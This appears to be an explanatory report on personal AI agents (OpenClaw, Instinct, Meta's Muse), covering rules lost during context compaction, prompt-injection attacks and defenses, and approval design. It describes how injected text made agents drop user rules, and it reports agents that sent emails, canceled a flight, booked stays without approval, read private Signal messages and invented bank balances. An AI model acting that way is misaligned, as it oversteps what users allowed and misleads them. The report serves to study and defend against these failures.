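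Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organization, such as a $100 spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, because training makes models refuse requests that break those norms anyway. Most instructions people give a personal assistant are of the first kind. Deleting email, for example, is an ordinary task that no model will refuse on principle.

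Chen's 30% comes from summaries with tight word limits, so it is not an estimate for any product. When Chen loosened the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%. But each session had only one compaction, and an assistant that runs for weeks will go through many. If a rule has an 80% chance of surviving each one, it has a 33% chance of surviving five (0.8^5). *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that repeated compression also makes agents more erratic, since the rate of succeeding in all three attempts at a task (pass^3) fell faster than the rate of succeeding in at least one of three (pass@3).

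### Keeping restrictions outside the conversation

The obvious remedy is to store the rules where compaction can't remove them. Chen's version, called constraint pinning, puts them back into the context after every compaction. This returned all seven models to zero violations and added about 47 tokens. Putting a rule in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses never summarize, also helps. In Chen's tests, a rule there lost none of its effect, while violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry.

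But most people will keep giving instructions in the chat, so the harness has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that lists the restrictions separately and attaches the list to the summary. They report that it kept over 90% of the restrictions. When they instead told the ordinary summarizer to look out for restrictions, it still kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

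Rules that stay in place permanently can also cause problems. Yue's instruction was supposed to end once Yue had approved a list of deletions. A harness that pins "don't act until I tell you to" must recognize that approval and determine whether it covers only that list or every later one as well.

OpenClaw already had some of these protections when Yue used it. It kept a memory file that survived compaction, and before compacting, it could give the model a turn to save important notes. But Yue's rule was only in the chat, and saving it depended on the model judging it important. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a separate file for the owner's preferences, which the harness refreshes on every turn. The entries must be direct orders that begin with words like "Always" or "Never". The documentation also cites research in which models stopped applying a preference after a few turns,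 even though it was still in the context.

Storing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The compaction summaries may be part of the cause, since the one the paper reproduces changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

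Permissions don't have this weakness. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough. The drawback is that the owner then has to carry out the suggestions manually, or reconnect the account with more access after approving them.

### Instructions from strangers

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as an email. When the agent sorts an inbox, its model reads the owner's request and the emails as one text. The harness can label each part, and developers train models to take orders only from the owner, but the model processes the labels and the emails in the same way. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

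An agent can't ignore every instruction in an email, either. When the dental practice writes "please confirm by Friday", the user wants the assistant to act on it. A hostile email may make a request that looks as routine. The model has to judge whether the user would want the action, and an attacker who can send it many messages needs it to misjudge only one. In his January announcement, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry.

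The consequences of an injection depend on what the agent can do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent leak data or take an irreversible action. It cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

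A leak of this kind needs three things: private data, text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. If an agent reads strangers' web pages but has no private data, a hostile page can distort its answers, but there is nothing private to leak. An agent that works only with the owner's own files never sees the hostile text. An agent that can read everything but send nothing may mislead its owner, but it can't leak the data. An email account combines all three, because it holds years of private messages, anyone who knows the address can add to it, and it can send messages. Giving OpenClaw full access to a mailbox therefore creates the conditions for a leak, even if the owner connects nothing else.

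Prompt injection can also make an agent lose its rules. Chen tested what happens when an agent reads text, such as a document or a search result, written to make the summarizer leave out a rule. The table gives the share of sessions in which each model then broke the rule.

| Model | Whole conversation in view | Ordinary compaction | Compaction with injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 59% |
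| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 22% |

On average, the injected text made no difference, because ordinary compaction was already losing so many rules. Claude did better under attack, perhaps because the suspicious text drew attention to the rule, but with 27 sessions per figure, the improvement could be partly chance. These results came from one fixed wording. When Chen refined the wording against each model, every model failed, including one whose violations rose from 0% under the fixed wording to 65%. Attackers can refine their wording too, so a test with a fixed set of attacks will make an agent look safer than it is. Pinning brought violations back to zero against the fixed attack, but it protects only the rules someone has pinned.

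### What the defenses cost

One kind of defense scans incoming text for attacks, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, defenses based on detection "measure poorly". The project relies mainly on tracking where text came from. Ordinary code labels each stored memory as coming from the owner, the agent, an outside source or the system itself, and the model can't change the label. The agent can search for outside material, but the harness never loads it automatically or promotes it to long-term memory, however often the agent uses it.

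This makes the assistant forget some useful things. If a notes file contains anything from an outside source, nothing in the file can be promoted, including what the owner wrote. The labels also miss some outside content. When the owner asks for a summary of a web page, OpenClaw gives the summary the owner's label, because it doesn't yet track outside content in text the agent writes. The same documentation describes a hostile page whose summary gets the "untrusted" label, which is hard to reconcile with that limitation.

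Taking away one of the three ingredients is more dependable, but it limits some errands much more than others. In one of the two examples OpenClaw gave when announcing version 2.0, the agent watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends the parent a Telegram message about homework or activities. It reads private mail and text from outsiders, but it only needs to write to one person. If the harness fixes the recipient, the errand works as well as before, and a hostile email could at worst trigger a false alert to the parent.

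In the other example, the owner's brother sends a message asking which iPad the owner bought for their father. The agent searches the owner's email for the receipt and sends the brother the answer. The agent can't do this without reading private data, reading an outsider's message and replying to that outsider. The harness could limit the search to receipts, if the mail service allows that, or show the owner the reply before sending it. The second option works with any mail service, but the owner has to read the reply closely enough to notice anything besides the name of the iPad.

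## Instinct: actions without approval and the cost of checking

Instinct, which spread by invitation in August 2026, needs almost no setup and, unlike OpenClaw, doesn't run on the user's computer. It has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, and people reach it by iMessage, WhatsApp, email or phone, as they would a human assistant. Its founder, Noah Shinn, is a former research scientist at the AI company Sierra who helped introduce τ-bench and pass^k in 2024.

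Investors valued Instinct at $10 billion in late September, four times the figure reported a month earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). By then, purchases through Instinct were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel (Huxiu, 2026, *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元*). Travel bookings tend to be expensive and hard to reverse, so mistakes with them matter more than mistakes with groceries.

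### What users found useful

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026), Bhatia describes using Instinct after avoiding agents until September. Instinct tracked flight prices, contacted airlines about missing points, collected insurance quotes and built an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor would make within the budget. Every morning it sent a list of the emails that needed attention. Most of these were jobs Bhatia would otherwise have put off.

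In *Instinct invite* (2026), Neely, an adviser in Sydney, describes unprompted warnings about commute disruptions and suggestions that "genuinely caught me off guard". Neely had tried many assistants, and this was the first to become part of a daily routine. Neither user counted failures, and Neely's post included an invitation link, but both describe regular use rather than a demonstration.

Instinct needs deep access to users' data to do this work. According to Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), users who link a Google account give Instinct access to their calendar, email, documents and task lists. They can also share their payment cards, location, and usernames and passwords for other accounts.

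### The reported failures

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote in August that Instinct had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". Stanton disconnected the email account. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (The AI Downside, 2026) quotes the post and dates TechCrunch's report on the complaints to August 24.

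Bhatia later had the same problem when Instinct sent a reply to a company's PR representative while Bhatia was still working on the wording. Neither email did any harm, but two separate accounts make the fault credible. Instinct may be treating a request for an edit as permission to send. For example, "Make it shorter and thank her for the invitation" asks for a new draft, but a model could interpret it as the last change before sending.

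An X user, jasonoliver, asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it canceled the flight, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). This may have been a navigation error. Some booking sites show the refund only after the traveler starts a cancellation, so even a request to look up the terms can require the agent to press one "Cancel" button and stop before the next, which would cancel the ticket.

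**A $200 restaurant charge.** Another X user, daniel_li02 in Los Angeles, reported a $200 charge after Instinct made a restaurant reservation the user had not authorized. Direct Message News calls it a no-show fee in the headline and a cancellation fee in the text. If it was a no-show fee, the user may not have known about the booking until after the reserved time, while a cancellation fee would mean someone canceled too late. This report and the one about the flight are each based on a single user's post, and Instinct does not appear to have publicly responded to either.

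**An inbox summary after disconnection.** Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from a Google account and received a summary of the inbox hours later. When Vo asked why, the agent said it had stored the emails in plain text for later searches. A model's account of its own storage is weak evidence, like the OpenClaw agent's apology, but the summary shows that Instinct still had some of the emails. The AI Downside points out that it doesn't show Instinct was still collecting new ones.

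Peter Yang, a product designer, reported that Instinct would not delete stored Gmail records on request. The company later added a deletion tool to the settings, according to a blog run by the compliance firm Captain Compliance. Instinct also told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was taking the concerns seriously. Its privacy policy, revised two days after TechCrunch's report, treats ending access and deleting data as separate steps. In October, Bhatia still warned that disconnecting Gmail did not delete the stored emails.

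In the interview Huxiu published on October 1, Shinn described one check on incoming material, meant to stop prompt injection, and another on the agent's own actions. It is unclear whether the second check existed when Instinct sent Bhatia's email, but if it did, it failed to block the email.

### When an assistant should ask

After the mistake, Bhatia told Instinct to always ask permission. Like Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, this one could get lost unless the harness enforces it, for example by locking the function that sends email until the user approves.

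The harder problem is choosing which actions should require approval. Asking before every action makes the user supervise the whole errand, but an assistant that rarely asks will sometimes send the wrong email. Frequent requests can also make users check each one less carefully. If one request in fifty contains a mistake, the user will typically approve dozens of correct ones before seeing a wrong one, and by then may be pressing "Allow" without reading. There is little direct evidence on how carefully people read these requests, so the size of the effect is unknown.

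Most steps don't need approval, because they change nothing outside the agent. In the "Alex Turner" run that Wang and colleagues describe, only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it: renaming the account and sending a message to the wrong person. A harness that asked for approval before such changes would have interrupted the user twice, and either interruption could have exposed the mistake. The dentist errand might take thirty steps, but the user mainly needs to approve messaging the practice and accepting its offer.

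The flight cancellation shows the limits of this approach. A harness can easily recognize a function called `send_email`, but on a website every action is a click, and the same kind of click can open a page of terms or cancel a ticket. The harness has to infer from the page what the next click will do. If it guesses wrong, it either interrupts the user over a harmless click or lets a consequential one through without approval.

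The seller can help by adding its own confirmation. In *My first agentic purchase. Rubicon crossed*, Loosemore (2026) describes using Instinct to buy a saw blade and praises the Shopify checkout for having "just enough trust-increasing friction". The seller knows which step places the order, so it doesn't have to infer this from a screenshot.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

An assistant can act more freely when the user can undo the result. Moving a calendar entry back takes seconds. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, so the user can only send a correction. A canceled flight booking may be impossible to restore, and a new ticket may cost more.

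Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. Many restaurants let diners cancel without charge until a deadline, so a prompt notice about the booking could have saved the Los Angeles user $200 even without a confirmation step. A notice the next morning might have been too late. The harness can sometimes give the user time to reverse an action, for example by holding an email for ten minutes before sending it or by choosing a refundable hotel rate.

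*Revisable by Design* (2026) tests agents on simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks of 12 to 15 steps in which the user's requirements change partway through. The researchers labeled each tool by reversibility and varied the share of reversible tools from 100% to 25%. They counted wasted actions and repairs, including direct reversals and steps that only compensate for an earlier action. A second model graded the outcome using the emails, bookings and payment amounts as well as the agent's own report. However, 29,310 of the 30,561 runs used a scripted substitute for a language model, so most of the data test the researchers' theory rather than the behavior of real agents.

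Completing a task and recovering from a fault are different skills, and *UndoBench* (2026) measures them separately by introducing faults into simulated software. An agent that books hotels well may be poor at cleaning up after a failed booking. *UndoBench* warns that a high score doesn't make an agent safe to run unmonitored. An agent that handles one fault may still fail when one fault causes another.

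Real runs give some reason for concern. Wang and colleagues found that something flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs they studied, but no response removed the underlying error. These results leave out runs in which an agent recovered and finished the task.

Retrying can also repeat an action that already succeeded. Suppose an assistant orders two concert tickets and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. A conventional program can resend the same request with the same identifying code, called an idempotence key, so that the seller charges only once. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request again and may word it differently. If the software derives the key from the wording, the new key won't match the old one, and the user may end up with four tickets. The harness could instead assign one key to the purchase before the first attempt,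 or check the account for an existing order before retrying.

An agent's repeated attempts can do harm even when it spends no money. Resy, a restaurant booking service, temporarily suspended an Instinct user's account after the agent flooded the service with reservation attempts, according to a Business Insider report cited by Direct Message News.

### When checking is worth the time

Whether a user should check an assistant's work depends on how long checking takes and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the user's time is worth $0.50 a minute. Making a booking by hand takes 10 minutes, or $5. Telling the assistant what to do takes 2 minutes, or $1, and checking its work takes another 4 minutes, or $2. A mistake the user doesn't catch costs $200, as it did at the Los Angeles restaurant.

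If the assistant makes such a mistake in 5% of bookings, delegating without checking costs an average of $1 + 0.05 × $200 = $11, more than twice the $5 cost of booking by hand. If the user instead checks every booking before it takes effect, catches every mistake, and redoes those bookings by hand, the average cost is $1 + $2 + 0.05 × $5 = $3.25.

| Error rate | No check | Check catches every mistake | Check catches 80% of mistakes |
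|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.00 | $3.03 | $3.22 |
| 1% | $3.00 | $3.05 | $3.44 |
| 2% | $5.00 | $3.10 | $3.88 |
| 5% | $11.00 | $3.25 | $5.20 |
| 10% | $21.00 | $3.50 | $7.40 |

Without checks, delegation costs the same as doing the work by hand when the error rate is 2%. Below about 1%, checking costs more than it saves. With perfect checks, delegation saves money until the error rate reaches 40%, so even a rather unreliable assistant can be useful to a user who checks its work carefully.

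Few users will be that careful every time. At a 5% error rate, a user who catches fewer than 82% of mistakes would do better to make the booking by hand. Approval fatigue can therefore turn a saving into a loss even if the agent's error rate stays the same.

A good approval card can make checking much faster. If it shows the restaurant, date, party size and cancellation fee, the user might need only 15 seconds to read it. Even if this check catches only 80% of mistakes, the average cost at a 5% error rate is $3.33, almost the same as for the perfect four-minute check. But the user can't catch mistakes the card doesn't show, such as a second booking that the agent made by accident.

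The size of the possible loss matters as much as the error rate. If a mistake costs only $5, delegating without a check costs $1.25 on average at a 5% error rate, and a four-minute check isn't worth the time. Loosemore limited the possible loss by giving Instinct a temporary virtual debit card linked to a savings pot that held £20. In the example, a $20 cap on the loss would reduce the average cost of unchecked delegation from $11 to $2. Such a cap limits only new spending on that card, so it would not have saved jasonoliver's flight or stopped Stanton's email.

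The error rate in these calculations counts only mistakes that harm the user. An assistant that often fails to find a table but never books the wrong one might have a rate close to zero. No company has published this rate for its assistant, so users have to guess it from their own experience. Fifty good bookings in a row do not show that the rate is below 2%, because an assistant with a 2% error rate would have such a streak 36% of the time (0.98^50).

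### Who pays for a mistake

The user usually pays first, because the charge goes to their card. They can then try to recover the money from the seller, the card issuer or the company behind the assistant.

Users should not rely on Instinct for actions that require financial, legal or other judgment, according to its privacy policy, even though the product buys flights. The AI Downside describes the terms as heavily weighted against the user, but its examples concern data rather than money. They include a "perpetual and irrevocable" license to store and use material from users, including for training AI models. The privacy policy excludes Google Workspace data from that training and lets users opt out for most other data.

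The law is unsettled. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A restaurant could therefore argue that an assistant's booking binds the user. The user may also have trouble getting the card issuer to reverse the charge, because they gave the assistant the card. Direct Message News argues that the rules for disputed card payments assume fraud by a person, and that the law on acting for someone else assumes the agent is a person or a company.

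In a related case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether the airline had misrepresented how to claim bereavement fares. Air Canada had to compensate the passenger because its chatbot had misled him into buying a full-price ticket, according to the University of Ottawa's *Air Canada chatbot court case*. Two of the university's law professors, Marina Pavlovic and Florian Martin-Bariteau, had argued that such a decision was to be expected and that the principal behind an AI agent is responsible when it goes rogue.

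That reasoning could work against Instinct's users. Air Canada was clearly the principal behind a chatbot on its own website. When an assistant makes a purchase, the principal could be the user who gave it the card or the company that runs the assistant, and the ruling doesn't settle which.

The European Union's new disclosure rule protects the people an assistant contacts. Since August 2, companies have had to design any AI system that deals directly with people to disclose at the start that it is AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Constantin. A restaurant that knows it is talking to an AI can ask the diner to confirm the booking directly, but the rule doesn't determine who pays if the booking is a mistake.

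Liability would also affect how often assistants ask for approval. Instinct is free for users, and Shinn plans to earn commissions from sellers, arguing that an agent funded by advertising would manipulate its users. But a commission depends on the purchase going through, and every approval request gives the user a chance to back out. If Instinct had to refund the $200 mistakes in the example, a 5% error rate would cost it an average of $10 per unchecked booking and give it a strong reason to add better checks.

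## Meta's Muse: wide adoption and misuse of access

Instinct spread by invitation, but Meta could promote its assistant, Muse, to the more than 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Muse opened to adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. They can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse reached the UK on November 24 and the European Union's App Store in early December, according to MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent App Now Available in the EU* (2026).

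Muse is free, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavy users. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the free version should be enough for the vast majority of people and the subscriptions help cover computing costs. Muse has no advertising, though Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

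### How Meta limits what Muse can do

Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026, giving it access to their inboxes and calendars and letting it run unattended. Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice president, wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that this "didn't always work out as planned". The engineers designed the system assuming that an attacker might already be influencing the agent.

Each user gets a separate computer in Meta's cloud, divided into two parts. In one part, the agent reads web pages, runs programs and keeps the user's files. The other part holds the safety programs and the real passwords. Even if a hostile web page takes control of the agent, the agent should not be able to see the passwords or switch off the safety programs.

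Muse reaches email and other services through connectors, and users can let it read their email without letting it send any. Everything it does on the internet has to pass through Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. A permission can cover a single task, service or transaction, or last for a set time. Sentinel protects users better than the instruction Summer Yue typed to OpenClaw, because it is separate from the conversation and the agent can't override it. Meta executives told Axios that lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them, to keep people from approving requests by reflex.

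According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the assistant checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It can pay with a single-use card number, and it shows the user a complete record of what it has done and plans to do.

Meta also promises not to share conversations with its advertising systems. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that this is a policy that nothing in the design enforces. Meta has announced a version, planned for release by the end of the year, that would encrypt the cloud computer with a key only the user holds, so that the company couldn't read the contents.

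Sheasha expected Muse to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less harmful ones than without these safeguards. Meta offers researchers up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against one user. The size of these rewards suggests that Meta does not consider prompt injection solved.

### What the user figures show

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 21, according to Mark Zuckerberg (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). A Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), reported that around a quarter of account holders return each day. Together, these figures imply roughly 2.5 million daily users.

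Muse's adoption is much better evidence of demand than Facebook M's popularity, which showed mainly that people like a free concierge. Muse has attracted millions of people within weeks, and many of them come back. Heavy promotion can explain downloads, but it is less likely to explain daily use a month later.

The figures don't show how many people would pay for Muse, since it is free for most purposes. The daily figure may partly measure how well Muse gets people's attention. Muse sends messages that users didn't request, and a user who opens the app to read one counts as returning that day, whether or not the message was useful.

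The figures also don't count completed errands. A user who asks about the weather adds as much to the daily total as one for whom Muse correctly books a vacation. Failed errands might raise the total, because the user has to come back and fix them. To judge Muse as an assistant, one would need to know how many errands people gave it and how many it completed as they wanted.

*Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Meta had tested routing some tasks to a "human concierge" who made phone calls. Nothing suggests that Muse relies on people as heavily as M did, but a contractor's phone calls aren't evidence of what the software can do.

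### What Meta's employees reported

Paul's investigation, published on November 18, drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done without being asked. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse. Some employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought or products they hadn't ordered.

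One employee regularly used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing. In November, Muse added "BTW, two bank updates" to one of these chats and gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and feared that the balances belonged to someone else.

Another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). If this is accurate, it is the same kind of failure as Operator's egg purchase, even though Meta had promised that Muse would ask before buying anything. Sentinel may have treated the booking as already authorized, or failed to recognize it as a purchase. Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for its actions, so an ordinary customer might have had to pay for the stay.

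Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". The posts aren't enough to tell whether that is true. Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September, but it is unclear how many of them used Muse. A feedback group naturally collects complaints, but many employees who received a strange message may never have reported it.

Even a very rare fault would affect many people, because Muse has 2.5 million daily users. If one in 100,000 of them received a message like the one about the bank balances, that would be 25 people a day, or about 750 a month.

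Meta also told Fortune that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, with some functions that aren't available elsewhere (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). Companies test products on their staff to find such faults before customers do, so some of these faults may never have reached the public. But people outside Meta reproduced one of Reuters' findings, so the different versions can't explain all of them.

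### One permission, many uses

Muse reminded one employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee did not recall giving it access to other apps and called this "an extreme privacy violation". A colleague replied that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

Reuters described the post to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI on society, and worked with them to test it. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop but failed on an iPhone.

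Muse could read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. Signal encrypts a message on the sender's device and decrypts it on the recipient's, so no one in between can read it. But the recipient's device has to display the text. On Android, the message usually appears in a notification, and Muse had permission to read notifications. On the laptop, Muse combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which are meant to help people with disabilities operate a computer.

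The test shows that Muse could access the messages, but not that it reads them unprompted, because the testers had asked it to read them. The employee's reminder is evidence that Muse sometimes reads messages unprompted, but this evidence comes from only one person.

Meta replied that users had agreed to this access. A spokesperson told Fortune that Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app can request. Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm in the computer's settings. This conflicts with the employee's claim that Muse had the Android permission by default. Both accounts could be right if the internal version was set up differently.

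Even a user who explicitly opted in may not have expected Muse to read Signal. Someone might allow notification access so that Muse can see when a package arrives. A conventional app with that permission, such as one that shows notifications on a watch, does only what its developers programmed it to do. An agent's model chooses its actions as it runs, so it can use the same permission to read a private message, a medical reminder or a login code. The user has in effect agreed to every use the model might find for it.

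The connectors didn't prevent this because Muse bypassed them. Signal wasn't on the list of connected apps, so a user who checked the list might have concluded that Muse couldn't read it. The separate cloud computers didn't help either, because they keep one user's agent away from another user's data, and these messages came from the testers' own devices.

A narrower permission would reduce the problem. For example, the harness could pass on notifications only from apps the user had chosen, such as airline and delivery apps. Ordinary code could apply this filter before notifications reached the model, so the filter wouldn't depend on the model's judgment.

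Other companies have started to add their own limits. Apps on an iPhone can't normally read each other's data, but a program on a Mac can read the whole disk if the user permits it, according to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026). In October, after complaints about Muse, Apple announced warnings for when AI programs request data on a Mac. It changed its operating system again in November, after a columnist at *Inc.* accused Muse of reading private chats in the Mac's Messages app.

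On November 20, Signal began blocking screenshots by Apple's and Google's operating systems by default, to keep its users' messages from Siri AI and Gemini (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*). The block doesn't address the Android route, since notifications aren't screenshots. Signal users can hide message text in notifications, but they then have to open the app to read each message.

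Blocking access also takes away something users like. When Siri AI found a friend's message saying that a resort transfer was free, it did much the same thing as Muse did when it found the message from the employee's sister. But the Siri user had asked a question, while the Muse user hadn't known that Muse could read the conversation.

### A leak or an invention

Roberts told Reuters that many of the messages that looked like account mix-ups were hallucinations, and that Meta had already addressed them. In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told employees that Muse appeared to be inventing messages in response to built-in prompts intended to engage users between sessions. The invented messages tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security, and some gave people updates on their Bitcoin balances.

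This explanation is plausible. Suppose the harness starts a run by telling the model to send the user a helpful update, but the context window contains only material about tides. The model has learned what helpful updates look like, and a bank balance is a common example, so it may report a balance even though it has no account to check. A balance given to the cent is no more likely to be real, because a model can produce a precise figure as easily as a round one.

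A leak is harder to explain because each user's data is on a separate computer. But Sheasha notes that Muse sends limited data out of that computer to run the language model. If a fault in the shared systems sent one user's reply to another, the recipient might see what Meta's employees reported. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real or invented, though Ma's article describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations.

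The employee who received the message has no way to find out whether Muse made up the two balances or the message came from another user's session. They could check that neither balance was their own, but that would be true in either case. Checking whether the balances belonged to another user would require access to that person's accounts. The record of Muse's actions might not help either, because it should show no visit to a bank if Muse made up the figures, and it might also show none if the message came from someone else's session. Meta could search its own systems for the figures, but users would have to take its word for the result.

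A cautious user who can't tell whether the balances were real or invented has to disconnect every account and check every message from Muse. If the balances were real, Muse might also have been sending the employee's own information to strangers. If they were invented, the employee's data might be safe, but any other message from Muse might be false, including one confirming a dentist appointment.

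When a leak exposes someone's bank balance to another person, the recipient may complain, but the account holder probably never learns that anyone saw it. Complaints therefore can't show how many people a leak has affected.

### How readily models guess

If Meta's explanation is right, the choice of model may matter, because how readily a model guesses is separate from how many questions it can answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, the first guesses half the time and gives 150 false answers. The second is much easier to rely on because it guesses one time in twenty, which produces 15 false answers, and responds "I don't know" to the rest.

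Muse sent its strange messages without being asked a question, however. A model that admits ignorance when asked a question might still invent an update if its instructions require it to send one. Changing the instructions to let the model send nothing when it has no news may therefore help as much as changing the model.

### Access and trust

In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most cited concern about AI. Muse's rapid growth is consistent with that concern, because people can use an assistant every day without trusting it with much. The employee who received the bank balances, for example, had used Muse for tides and weather but had never connected a bank. Ten million accounts could all belong to people who have given Muse access to their email, or mostly to people who ask it for recipes. Axios considered it an open question whether ordinary consumers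 would give an agent more and more access.

Some people have decided against giving assistants this access. In *4 major reasons you won't catch me using Meta's Muse*, Grush (2026) wrote that an assistant working silently in the background was an appealing idea, but that Muse's deeper control of devices and apps created more chances for mistakes and security problems. Katie Jacobs Stanton and Claire Vo disconnected their accounts from Instinct after using it. Withdrawing access limits future damage, but as Vo found, it doesn't necessarily remove what the assistant has already stored.

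Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections in arguing against industry-wide safety standards. According to Paul, he argues that companies already have reasons to build safe products, because they want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal trouble. Meta's spending on isolation and bug bounties is some evidence for this. But users can punish only the failures they notice, and they usually don't notice when their data leaks to a stranger. Terms that make users responsible for Muse's actions also weaken the legal incentive, at least if courts uphold them.

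Regulators may be able to find out things about Muse that users can't. On November 23, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that the state was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Knudsen's office gave Meta 30 days to hand over documents on how it uses Muse users' data, whether it creates a profile "for every person in the user's life", and how well it keeps minors out. The question about profiles concerns people who may never have agreed to Muse's terms, because an assistant with access to one person's messages also collects information about everyone who writes to that person.

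Internal records could show whether the bank balances belonged to real customers. The demand is an early step and doesn't establish that Meta broke any law. Knudsen's office has not named the other states.

Businesses also have to decide how much access to give assistants, and they can refuse it even when a user trusts the assistant completely. Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said the bank won't let agents enter customers' accounts and act for them, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site.

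## Amazon's block on outside shopping agents

On the evening of September 20, 2026, twelve days after Meta launched Muse, people using it to shop on Amazon began to see a pop-up that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use." Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

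*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's complaints about Meta's Muse agent. Amazon says that Meta never said Muse would access the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also alleges that Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts.

Meta did not answer reporters' questions about the block. It had already promised in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". That promise and Amazon's claim about the login details can both be true if Meta stores a copy of the passwords on its computers but keeps them from the language model. If that copy leaked, Amazon would have to deal with the hijacked accounts.

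Two of Amazon's other complaints are hard to satisfy together. Amazon objects that Muse can open a customer's purchase history when asked (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). It also objects that agents recommend products without considering the customer's past purchases, but an agent could hardly consider them without seeing the purchase history.

### How a website recognizes an agent

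With each page request, a browser sends a line of text, called the user-agent string, that names the browser and its version. An agent can add its own name to the string, and the site can then refuse the request or limit the agent to certain pages. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in text sent with their requests, according to Deutscher.

But a program can send any text, including the name of an ordinary browser. A digital signature is harder to fake because only the agent's developer has the secret key that produces it. Signatures stop one agent from posing as another, but they don't expose an agent that sends no signature and poses as a person.

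A site has to rely on clues to find undeclared agents, such as a form completed faster than anyone can type or a request from a data center instead of a home. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so its network address may reveal it. An agent in a browser on the customer's laptop is harder to detect because it shares the customer's network address and login.

Clues also produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 visits come from agents, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human visits. It will block 90 visits by agents and 99 by people, so more than half of the visits it blocks will be human.

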